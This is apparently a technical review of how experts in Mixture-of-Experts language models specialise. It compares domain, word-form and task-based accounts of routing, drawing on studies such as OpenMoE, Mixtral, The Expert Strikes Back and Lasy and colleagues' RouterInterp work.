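Domain specialisation, as defined for OLMoE, is the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert. It therefore corresponds to recall, not precision, and leaves out what else the expert receives. Suppose arXiv makes up 1% of all text, and an expert runs for every arXiv token and for 12.5% of tokens overall. Its domain specialisation for arXiv is 100%, but only 8% of its tokens come from arXiv ($0.01 / 0.125$), so "runs on arXiv papers" would have an F1 of 0.15 as a description of the expert. Lasy and colleagues compared the make-up of each expert's tokens with that of the whole corpus. They found some experts with sharp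 peaks on one type of text, but no distinct group of dedicated specialists across a layer.

Routing counts also measure only which tokens an expert receives, not what it does with them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes that a true domain expert should both receive text from its domain and promote concepts from that domain in its output. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that domains rely on different neurons within the same expert, and that routing alone could not produce differences this large. An expert that receives tokens evenly from all subjects may therefore still process those subjects differently.

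The hardest alternative to exclude is that the router responds to words, and routing differs between domains only because their words do. If numbers and symbols make up 30% of the tokens in scientific papers and 5% in novels, an expert that handles them wherever they occur would have a domain specialisation of 30% for papers and 5% for novels without any sensitivity to science. For this reason, Muennighoff and colleagues describe domain and vocabulary specialisation as closely linked. To separate the two, researchers would need to test whether the same word goes to different experts in texts on different subjects.

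## The view that experts sort tokens by word form and grammar

Another view is that routers assign tokens to experts by word form and grammar, and that subject matter has little influence. Under this view, one expert receives commas, another possessives and a third numbers, and an expert seems to favour science or fiction only because the two use different words. Most of the evidence comes from work published between 2021 and 2024 on models that are small or weak by current standards.

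The view holds that tokens with a similar form or grammatical role tend to share experts, and that a token's identity, meaning its vocabulary entry, largely determines its experts whatever the surrounding text. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a router could send every occurrence of "bank" to the same expert while grouping words regardless of grammar.

### Counting tokens and correcting for common ones

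The simplest way to summarise the router's selections is to list the tokens each expert receives most often, but common tokens dominate such lists. In *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), whose model has 32 experts per MoE layer, the line break is among the ten most frequent tokens for more than three-quarters of the experts.

The remedy is to compare an expert's tokens with the whole corpus. Let $P(t)$ be the share of all tokens that are token $t$, and $P(t \mid i)$ the share among the tokens that expert $i$ receives. Their ratio is

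$$\frac{P(t \mid i)}{P(t)} = \frac{P(i \mid t)}{P(i)}.$$

The right-hand side divides the share of $t$'s occurrences that go to expert $i$ by the share of all tokens that go to expert $i$. Comparing with the corpus is therefore the same test as comparing with the expert's usual rate.

For example, an expert might run for 6.25% of tokens, the average when each token uses 2 of 32 experts. If "the" makes up 5% of both the corpus and the expert's tokens, the ratio is 1, and the expert receives "the" at the same rate as tokens overall. If "would" makes up 0.1% of the corpus and 1% of the expert's tokens, the ratio is 10, and the expert receives 62.5% of all occurrences of "would". A list ranked by raw count would still put "the" above "would".

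### Token lists from 2021 and 2022

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, studied a model with a single expert layer halfway through, which sent each token to one of 128 experts. They listed the five tokens that the model had most often just read when it used a given expert. For expert 5, these were "year", "years", "billion", "million" and "tonnes". Expert 72's list contained forms of "to be", expert 101's contained single letters, and expert 125's contained "his", "'s", "its", "their" and "our".

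They concluded that the model chose experts based mainly on "fairly superficial signals". They also suggested that the words in a group tend to be followed by similar words. A noun is likely after any possessive, for example, so processing possessives together could help a model predict the next token. But their lists cover only 21 experts, and they noted that for many others the choice depended on longer context and was harder to display.

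In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and colleagues examined a model with an encoder, which reads a text with gaps in it, and a decoder, which writes the missing passages. They inspected the routing by hand and found encoder experts for punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, and numbers. They had selected these examples, and many others showed no clear pattern.

They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder. They also measured how widely the router spread the special tokens that mark the gaps. The spread was equivalent to an even split over about 3 to 9 of the 32 experts in the encoder, depending on the layer, and about 30 in the decoder.

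A multilingual version of the model sent the English "for" and the French "pour" to the same expert. These are different vocabulary entries, so the grouping supports the claim about grammar rather than the claim about token identity. No expert specialised in a language. Zoph and colleagues thought this might be because load balancing applied to small groups of texts in only a few languages. DeepSeek's researchers later gave much the same reason for weak domain specialisation.

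### Mixtral and OpenMoE

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for topic specialists in Mixtral-8x7B and found no obvious ones. In the first, middle and last layers, the distribution of tokens across the eight experts was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. Samples of routed text instead showed patterns related to the form of the text. Indentation in code went to the same experts, and the tokens that make up a word such as "Question" often went to the same expert.

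They also measured how often two neighbouring tokens had the same top-ranked expert. Chance would give 12.5%, but the rate was 14–15% in the first layer and 24–28% in the middle one. Sorting by word doesn't readily explain the rise, because neighbouring tokens are usually different words with different grammatical roles. Something neighbours share, such as context, probably affects routing in the middle of the model, although a few experts receiving a large share of the tokens would also raise the rate.

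*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) tested grammar more directly. In six models, it found experts that favoured particular parts of speech, and a token's path through the experts predicted its part of speech with high accuracy. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nuriyev and Kulp later recovered the input tokens themselves from expert selections with 91.2% accuracy.

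Results like these show that routing carries a lot of information about words, but not that the word determines the routing. Suppose "bank" goes to expert 1 in texts about rivers and expert 2 in texts about money, and no other word goes to either. Knowing the expert is then enough to identify the word, even though the context determined which of the two ran.

Xue and colleagues made the strongest claim about token identity. They compared routing in OpenMoE by domain, programming language, natural language, task, position in the text and vocabulary entry. Routing differed little between domains and more between languages, with Japanese and Korean both favouring expert 14, for example. The clearest pattern was for individual tokens. The token "ed" appears at the end of many different words and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went overwhelmingly to a few fixed experts.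 They called this "context-independent specialisation" and concluded that the router chooses experts by token identity rather than high-level meaning.

The experts also grouped related words. "Can", "will" and "would" were among the top tokens of expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" among those of expert 30. Expert 21 seemed to prefer code and mathematics, which Xue and colleagues traced to its preference for "=", "and" and line breaks.

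The pattern formed early in training. Routing for "ed" and "an" was almost identical at every saved stage, even after the training objective changed and the share of code fell from 52% to 20%. The stages were 200 billion tokens apart, so it is unclear exactly when the routing settled. Xue and colleagues suspected that it settled during the warm-up phase at the very start, and proposed that developers could stop training the router after that phase.

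Plots showed the same dependence on token identity in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral, possibly because Mixtral's developers built it from a dense model.

These plots pool all occurrences of a token, so a token that goes to "only a few experts" may still switch between them depending on context. Hayashi and colleagues similarly object that Xue and colleagues never checked whether the same token kept its experts in different contexts.

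### The same word in different contexts

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of whether meaning affects routing. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For instance, "carry" has one sense when someone carries camping gear and another when sound carries over water. Each prompt asked the model to define the word in its context and ended with the word itself. The six models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two Mixtral models and two Llama 4 models.

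These models have between 8 and 256 routed experts per layer, so raw overlaps are not comparable. If $k$ of $N$ experts run for each token, two random selections share $k^2/N$ experts on average. For two selections that share $o$ experts, Olson and colleagues therefore calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical selections. In DeepSeek-R1, 8 of 256 routed experts run, so chance is 0.25 shared experts. Sharing six gives a score of $5.75/7.75$, or 0.74.

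In all six models, the score was higher when the word kept its sense ($p < 0.001$). The gap was widest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size, although the smaller Llama 4 model was an exception.

A second experiment changed the word and kept the rest of the sentence. For example, it replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either "splendid", which preserves the meaning, or "notable", which does not. Overlap with the original was again higher when the meaning stayed the same. Token identity can't explain this result, because every replacement is a different word from the original.

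But the effects are small. The average gaps between the two conditions are at most about 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, a gap of that size would mean that a change of sense replaces, on average, less than half an expert out of eight. Differences in sense also often come with differences in grammar. For example, "carry" takes an object in the camping sentence but not in the sentence about sound. The experiments refute the claim that token identity alone determines routing, but it may still be the largest influence.

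Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick varied the context more widely. They put the word "apple" in everyday and coding text, and compared which experts gpt-oss-20b used for it. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. This happens because the hidden state in early layers is still close to the token's initial vector, and each attention layer adds more information from the surrounding text.

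*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an even larger effect for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". At the first routing step, the sets of experts selected for the two uses had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.14. This was a single comparison in a model with an unusual router, so it is weak evidence about standard designs.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe that OpenMoE's result came from insufficient training, but they did not test this. OpenMoE was weak, scoring 26.2% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, but DeepSeekMoE showed the same pattern with nearly twice as much training data. OpenMoE's routing also stayed fixed as training went on, with no sign of growing sensitivity to context. Depth does not explain the difference either, because Xue and colleagues plotted the third of four MoE layers, well into the model. Their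 plots pool occurrences, which is at least as likely an explanation as insufficient training.

### How much the token explains at each depth

Hayashi and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 routed experts, of which eight run. They had the model write 851 versions of a sorting function in C and compared routing at matching positions. They treated two versions as equivalent if they compiled to identical machine instructions. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of eight experts, with layers numbered from 0.

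| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Two occurrences of the same token in different programs shared roughly 6.6 of their eight experts in layer 0 and 4.8 in layer 26. Two different tokens shared about 1.5 in layer 0 and 2.5 in layer 26. Token identity therefore nearly determines which experts are used at the start of this model. It still strongly influences the choice in the middle, where context also matters.

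These figures probably overstate the token's influence on expert choice in ordinary text, because every program answered the same request. Hayashi and colleagues also followed 20 pairs of programs from the point where they diverged. Over the next 200 tokens, similarity for matching tokens fell from 0.58 to 0.29, or from about 5.9 shared experts to 3.6.

The similarity between different tokens also needs a correction. Hayashi and colleagues compare it with 0.016, the value for random choices among equally used experts, and attribute the excess to shared context. But one expert in layer 14 ran for 67% of all tokens, so two tokens picked at random would both use it about 45% of the time ($0.67^2$). Two random selections from equally used experts would share an average of only 0.25 experts across the whole layer. Some of the excess must therefore come from experts that run often throughout C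 code.

The layers where token identity matters most may not have the clearest grammatical groups. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 most frequent tokens for each expert over about 4.5 million positions, in a model that uses part of the hidden state directly as its routing scores. The lists were noisy in the early layers, while stable groups of punctuation, function words and numbers appeared from the middle layers onwards. An early router may therefore route each word consistently without grouping words in a way a person would recognise. However, the lists do not correct for how common each token is overall, which could account for some of the noise.

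In later layers, describing an expert often requires mentioning both the form of its tokens and their context. *The Expert Strikes Back* automatically labels experts in layer 24 of one model. One label covers connecting words in philosophical, legal and logical propositions, and another covers brackets and assignment symbols in code. For gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues found that explanations based on token statistics predicted routing less accurately (0.30) than explanations based on SAE latents (0.49). *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that, across six MoE architectures, the part of the hidden state that drives routing mostly leaves out token identity, and that a colon takes different paths through the experts depending on its function.

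### One kind of token, several operations

Even an expert that receives only commas can treat them differently, because its input also carries information from the surrounding text.

Suppose one entry of the hidden state, $c$, is 1 for commas and 0 for other tokens, and another entry, $l$, is 1 inside a list and −1 between clauses. A router that scores an expert by $c$ alone will send it both kinds of comma. In that expert, one neuron can compute $\max(0, l)$ and another $\max(0, -l)$. A comma in a list then activates only the first neuron, which might make "and" more likely as the next word, while a comma between clauses activates only the second, which might make "but" more likely.

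The routing record would be the same in both cases. Lasy and colleagues argue that real experts work similarly, applying separate transformations to different kinds of input.

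## The view that each expert performs a narrow task

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee went beyond the routing record and examined what experts add to the hidden state. They concluded that experts mostly perform narrow tasks.

Their main example is an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, the language used to typeset most mathematical papers. They argue that the name "mathematics expert" would be too broad, because the expert keeps notation well formed but doesn't seem to supply mathematical knowledge. A list of its input tokens would also be misleading, because many of them are variables and formatting commands rather than brackets.

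They had two reasons to expect a whole expert to perform one describable task. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, and their tests of individual neurons suggested that neurons in experts respond to a single concept more often than neurons in dense models do.

### Reading an expert's output as words

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each vocabulary entry. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the final hidden state is a sum of contributions from all the experts and attention steps. The logit lens applies the same matrix to one contribution by itself. For an expert's output vector $v$, the scores are

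$$\ell = v\,W_U.$$

Suppose $v = (2, -1)$, and the columns of $W_U$ are $(1, 0)$ for a closing brace, $(0, 1)$ for "the" and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a comma. The scores are 2, −1 and 0.5, so this expert promotes the closing brace.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which is often untrue in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied it to the hidden states of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a dense model, on a sample passage and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Herbst and colleagues also consider the lens unreliable in early layers and rely on it mainly in later ones.

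### How a language model labels an expert

To find text that shows an expert at work, they took one random 32-token passage from each document in a version of the Pile until they had 2 million tokens. They then ranked the passages for each expert by

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert,$$

where $s$ is a passage, $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight and $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ is the norm, or length, of the expert's output vector.

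They did not rank by routing weight alone because an expert can receive a high weight and still output almost nothing. For example, an expert might have a routing weight of 0.4 and an output of length 0.5 on one token, and a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 20 on another. Despite its higher weight on the first token, it changes the hidden state by only 0.2 there, compared with 2 on the second. The size of the change is still an imperfect guide to its importance, because another expert's output may cancel it.

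The rest of the procedure uses Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model from Google, in two roles:

1. The explainer receives 20 passages picked at random from the expert's top 40, with the expert's tokens marked. It also sees up to five of the highest-scoring tokens in each passage and the three words that the expert most promotes at each one, according to the logit lens. It writes a label of 3 to 12 words.
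2. The scorer receives the label, 10 more of the top 40 passages, and 10 passages in which other experts in the same layer were active. It decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the label, and the F1 score measures how often it is right.

Herbst and colleagues labelled nearly 1,100 experts this way, in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and many for Qwen3 scored above 0.9.

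These scores are less impressive than they look. Lasy and colleagues point out that a scorer that always answered yes would get 0.67, and labels made by the same method did much worse on their stricter test. The scorer also never receives the words an expert promotes. A high score therefore shows that a label fits the expert's input tokens, but it doesn't test the main claim, which is about what the expert does with those tokens.

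The procedure also favours narrow answers. The explainer's instructions call for a "single, precise hypothesis" and require it to find the common thread across all examples. An expert with three unrelated tasks would probably get a label for the most prominent one, or a vague label that covers all three.

The five failures that Herbst and colleagues analysed show the first of these problems. One OLMoE expert responds before verbs in general, including "pull", "call" and "raise", but it was labelled as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. Using that label, the scorer accepted only 1 of the 10 genuine passages and none of the non-genuine ones, for an F1 of 0.18. A Qwen3 expert labelled as handling connecting words in philosophical, legal and logical propositions scored only 0.30. Herbst and colleagues found that it responds to explanations and causal reasoning on any subject, and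 that references to Socrates and Murphy's law had misled the explainer.

Some labels are too vague to identify a particular expert. Of the 63 labels listed for layer 1 of OLMoE, 22 begin with "Mid-word", and many of these also mention proper nouns or technical terms. These labels may be accurate, but they don't show that each of these experts has its own task.

### Four kinds of role

Herbst and colleagues sorted the labels into four kinds of role:

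| Role | Example | Where it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological: assembling words from fragments | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | "amine" in "glutamine" | word fragments such as "iaz" and "endar" |
| Syntactic: continuing grammatical patterns | ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | "and" in "boots and the like" | "alike", "like" |
| Semantic: supplying knowledge of a field | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | legal and patent documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
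| Operational: keeping the format valid | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX commands such as `\mathbf{b}` | closing braces |

The study suggests that these roles roughly follow the order of the layers, from word fragments through grammar and knowledge to formatting. The examples fit this only loosely. The patent expert is in layer 4 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 15, well before the middle. The study also doesn't count how many experts have each role, so it is unclear how common each role is.

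Experts with a semantic role partly fit the subject view, and Herbst and colleagues say that they closely resemble domain experts. Other labels fit the word-form view. In the last two layers of OLMoE, these include words beginning with "dis", words beginning with "sp" and the letter "f" at the start of a word. These experts can be described as completing words, but a list of their input tokens would describe them almost as well. The task view is most informative when an expert's inputs and outputs differ.

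Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE, for example, mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but its strongest outputs come in writing about role-playing games. After "go into", it promotes "instance" and "dungeon". Based on its input tokens alone, it would look like an expert in function words, because the connection with games appears only in the surrounding text and the words it promotes.

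Expert 59 very probably handles more than role-playing games, although Herbst and colleagues describe it as an entire expert dedicated to them. The average OLMoE expert runs for 12.5% of tokens, or 250,000 of the 2 million in the sample. Even at a tenth of that rate, expert 59 would have received 25,000 tokens, but its 40 top passages contain only 1,280. The label describes what the expert does when its output is largest, and it could do something quite different the rest of the time.

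### Measuring how narrow the output is

They also measured specialisation without labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters of tokens with similar columns in the unembedding matrix. One of the 5,000 clusters contains "bee", "bees" and "honey".

Let $P_i(c)$ be the share of expert $i$'s tokens that fall in cluster $c$, and $Q(c)$ the average of that share over all experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

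$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M(c) = \frac{P_i(c)+Q(c)}{2}.$$

The score is 0 if the expert's distribution over clusters matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions have no clusters in common. Herbst and colleagues calculated it separately for the tokens each expert receives and the tokens the expert promotes.

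| OLMoE expert | Input score, 10 clusters | Input score, 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 clusters | Output score, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Output scores across the model rose sharply in the late layers and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert in a broad subject would already stand out with 10 clusters, so experts that stand out only with 5,000 must be promoting small sets of related tokens, as a narrow task would require.

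But finer clusters tend to raise this score for any expert that differs from the average. Suppose the vocabulary has four equally common clusters, and an expert promotes only the first and third, equally often. The score is 0.31. If we merge the first cluster with the second and the third with the fourth, both the expert and the average are split evenly between the two merged clusters, and the score falls to 0. Merging can hide a difference between the expert and the average, but it can't create one. Herbst and colleagues made each set of clusters separately, so the small clusters don't fit exactly inside the large ones, but the same tendency should apply.

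They did correct for a related problem, which is that an expert that processes few tokens will differ from the average by chance, and more so with many clusters. For each expert, they simulated a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's average distribution, and subtracted the random expert's expected score from the real expert's score. For an expert that receives 125,000 of the million tokens used here, this noise would be about 0.007 with 5,000 clusters.

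The correction therefore matters mainly for rarely used experts. It does not correct for finer clusters revealing real differences, which affects both broad and narrow specialists.

The comparison also assumes that 10 clusters correspond to broad subjects. The only example given at that level is a cluster of word stems that includes "synth", "correl", "walked" and "argued". If the large clusters are like this one, an expert that specialises in biology could still get a low score because it promotes words from several of them. A better test would compare real experts with an artificial one that promotes biology words in general.

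The output scores partly address the concern about peak examples, because they cover all the tokens an expert receives in the sample. The role-playing expert's score of 0.417 means that the words it promotes are unusual for its layer even when its ordinary tokens are included. The score doesn't show that those words are about games, and it gives tiny outputs the same weight as large ones.

A label can score well and still misdescribe what an expert does. The label for the names expert, about names from non-Western cultures, has an F1 of 0.88. On closer study, Herbst and colleagues found that the expert receives fragments such as "iy" and "az" and promotes similar-looking fragments. They concluded that it detects letter patterns that happen to be common in such names.

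### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts promote the words their labels suggest, using 10 random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. Gemini wrote 20 short prompts for each expert, working only from the label, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand. Each prompt has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". One prompt for the role-playing expert is "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", with "mana" as the target.

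They measured each expert's contribution to the target by direct logit attribution. This works like the logit lens but also accounts for the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before the unembedding. The rescaling depends on the whole hidden state, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around the state's actual value. The contribution of an output $v$ to the logit of token $t$ is then

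$$A_t(v) = \tilde{n}(v) \cdot w_t,$$

where $\tilde{n}$ stands for the approximated normalisation and $w_t$ for the unembedding column that belongs to $t$. The contributions of all components approximately add up to the token's logit, which makes it possible to rank the experts in a layer.

An expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer on prompts written for it, and was sometimes the top one. It did not run in 80% of cases when the prompt was a control written for another expert in the same layer.

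Both results look weaker when compared with chance. The average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is no sign of unusual selectivity. An expert that runs is almost certain to rank in the top eight, because only eight experts in the layer contribute anything. However, experts ran on most of the prompts written for them, compared with an average rate of 12.5%. This is good evidence that the labels predict when experts run, even on new text. It is weaker evidence about what the experts contribute, because only their ranking among the eight matters for that.

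The test also doesn't remove anything from the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect, with everything else held constant, from its total effect, which includes the responses of later components. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect, while ablation measures the total effect. An expert in layer 4 has 11 layers after it, so much of its influence may be indirect.

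Research on dense models shows that a component's direct and total effects can differ. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied the language model Chinchilla and found that total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat", and that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a small model in which later layers erase an earlier attention component's output. Direct logit attribution gave that component a large contribution even when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found that, in models that find formulas to fit data, direct logit attribution selected more components than necessary, compared with methods that replace activations and measure the result.

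Some evidence supports the logit lens as a measure of direct effects. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that it gave largely the same results as replacing activations along direct paths to the output. This result does not show how later layers respond.

Herbst and colleagues say their test captures the "true causal mechanics" of the model, which attribution cannot establish. Elsewhere they are more cautious and recommend treating the labels as tentative summaries and checking them with ablations.

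## The view that each expert covers many unrelated features

The labels in *The Expert Strikes Back* came from each expert's 40 strongest passages, a tiny part of what the expert processes. Lasy and colleagues also tried to describe the rest. They concluded that an expert usually handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features rather than a single subject or task. One of their experts responds to C preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs.

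Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert covers many "micro-domains" that are not closely related. Micro-domains are narrow categories, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures within medicine. Under the contrasting Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert covers one coherent domain, so similar micro-domains share an expert. The term "superposed" extends the idea of superposition from neurons to experts.

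Lasy and colleagues present both hypotheses as explanations of why MoE models work well. But nearly all their evidence is about which tokens go to which expert, and a router could send unrelated topics to the same expert without improving the model.

### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, and text contains far more than 32 narrow topics, so some experts must cover several. This rules out one narrow topic per expert, but it doesn't favour either hypothesis, since an expert in medicine would also cover many narrow topics. The hypotheses differ only on whether the topics an expert covers resemble each other.

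The argument for grouping unrelated topics is that overlapping features interfere with each other only when they are active together. Suppose two experts have to cover anatomy, diseases, preprocessor directives and spices. A sentence about heart failure activates features for both anatomy and diseases, which interfere if one expert stores them in overlapping directions. If one expert instead covers anatomy and preprocessor directives while the other covers diseases and spices, each will rarely have both of its topics active at once. Lasy and colleagues add that load balancing over small batches can also lead experts to cover unrelated topics, because it spreads the tokens of one subject over many experts.

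The interference argument includes a benefit of mixing topics but not the drawback. Anatomy and diseases draw on much of the same knowledge, and an expert that handled both would need to store it only once. Whether mixing helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) compared the two arrangements directly in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*. They replaced the router with a fixed table that assigned every vocabulary entry to one of 64 experts before training, then trained models on Reddit discussions with several versions of the table.

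| How tokens reach experts | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Similar tokens go to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Similar tokens go to different experts | 23.17 |
| Random assignment | 23.22 |
| Assignment that evens out the load | 23.16 |
| Learned router (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
| No experts | 24.90 |

Of the models with experts in this table, the one that grouped similar tokens performed worst. Deliberately separating similar tokens worked no better than ignoring similarity, so the experiment shows that grouping hurt performance without showing any particular benefit from mixing. Part of the harm may come from uneven load, because clusters of similar tokens differ in size.

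The kind of interference that Lasy and colleagues describe can't explain this result. Each position in a text holds exactly one vocabulary entry, so an expert never has to process two entries at the same position. Roller and colleagues tried separation for a different reason, which was that telling similar tokens apart takes more capacity. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion of the interference argument but not the argument itself.

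### The cluster test

To test the hypotheses on real models, Lasy and colleagues used SAE latents as stand-ins for micro-domains. For each expert, they took the 20 latents that best predicted when that expert ran. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, and an embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors. The researchers then grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents fell into.

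By their reading, one coherent domain should give a count of 1, and 20 unrelated latents should give a count close to 20. Even random latents would sometimes share a cluster, though. If there are 50 clusters of equal size, a random latent misses a given cluster with probability 0.98, and all 20 miss it with probability $0.98^{20} = 0.668$. The expected number of clusters with at least one latent is therefore

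$$50\,(1 - 0.98^{20}) = 50 \times 0.332 \approx 16.6.$$

The average count was 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for superposed specialisation, but they acknowledge that experts "retain some thematic coherence" because the counts are below the random level.

The random level is probably too high, which would make the experts look more coherent than they are. Clusters of descriptions are unlikely to be equal in size, since many latents respond to things like punctuation in code. If five of the 50 clusters held 60% of the latents and the other 45 shared the rest evenly, 20 random latents would fall into only 12.0 clusters on average. Shuffling the real latents among the experts would give a fairer comparison.

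But a count of 1 is also too strict a prediction for domain specialisation. The average expert in both models runs for 12.5% of tokens. If every token belonged to exactly one of 50 equally common clusters, an expert would need at least 6.25 clusters to reach 12.5%. Real tokens activate many latents at once, so this minimum doesn't strictly apply, but it shows that a broad domain could easily span several clusters. An expert in medicine might have latents for anatomy, drugs, surgery, dosages and the format of medical citations, and sorting all text into 50 groups might well separate them.

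Assigning each latent to at most one expert, the one it supported most strongly, may also have raised the counts. If two experts favour medical text, one may be assigned most of the medical latents, leaving the other with a more varied list.

The test's main weakness is that it counts clusters without measuring how far apart they are. An expert that covers anatomy and diseases gets a count of 2, as does an expert that covers anatomy and preprocessor directives, yet the hypotheses differ on whether an expert's topics are related. Comparing the average distance between an expert's latents with the average for shuffled latents would address this. Without that comparison, the test is good evidence against experts with one narrow topic, but weaker evidence that an expert's topics are unrelated.

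Lasy and colleagues also point out that predicting routing takes many latents. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier's F1 score was 0.28 with one active latent per token, 0.62 with eight and 0.79 with 128. This doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses either, because predicting routing to an expert specialised in medicine would also take many latents to cover the field.

Their individual examples show unrelated topics more directly. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which they picked at random, responds to:

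- words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister"
- symbols and formal terms in code, mathematics and legal citations
- the last parts of brand names, as in "Leica Microsystems GmbH"
- electronic components, such as diodes and resistors

It is hard to think of a subject that includes both bruises and resistors.

### How RouterInterp describes an expert

The descriptions come from a method called RouterInterp, which works in three steps. A separate test then scores each description.

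**Finding the latents that matter.** Let $r_i$ be the router score of expert $i$ and $\tau_i$ the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert's margin is

$$m_i = r_i - \tau_i,$$

and the expert runs when this is positive. Take four experts with scores 1, 2, −1 and 0, and $k = 2$. Expert 1's rivals have scores of 2, −1 and 0, of which the second highest is 0, so its margin is 1. For expert 4 the second-highest rival score is 1, so its margin is −1.

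RouterInterp estimates how much each latent $f$ adds to the margin by

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i,$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's activation, $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state and $\nabla_x m_i$ is the gradient of the margin. If a latent adds 1.5 to expert 1's margin, removing it would bring the margin down to about −0.5, and expert 4 would run instead. The method then averages the positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert and subtracts the average over tokens that did not. This difference favours latents that help to decide the routing over latents that are active everywhere. Each expert keeps its top 45.

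For each latent, the method collects passages in which the latent is active, then compares those where the expert runs with those where it does not, to find what other condition must hold for the expert to run. For instance, a latent for opening brackets might be active in both prose and code, while the expert runs only for brackets after a function name.

Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, reads the examples grouped by latent and writes one description of when the expert runs. It is instructed to merge groups that share a pattern and keep distinct patterns separate.

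GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scores the description by reading it with 100 new passages. The expert runs at least once in 15 of them, and the tokens it runs on are highlighted. It never runs in the other 85, where random tokens are highlighted instead. The model rates each passage from 0 to 4 for how well a highlighted token fits the description in context, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the expert ran.

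To check the scorer, two people and the model each judged 150 passages for 25 experts. The two people agreed on 81% of passages, and the model agreed with a person on 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between the model and a person. The model therefore seems to apply the descriptions about as consistently as people do, although the two people agreed only moderately.

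### What the scores measure

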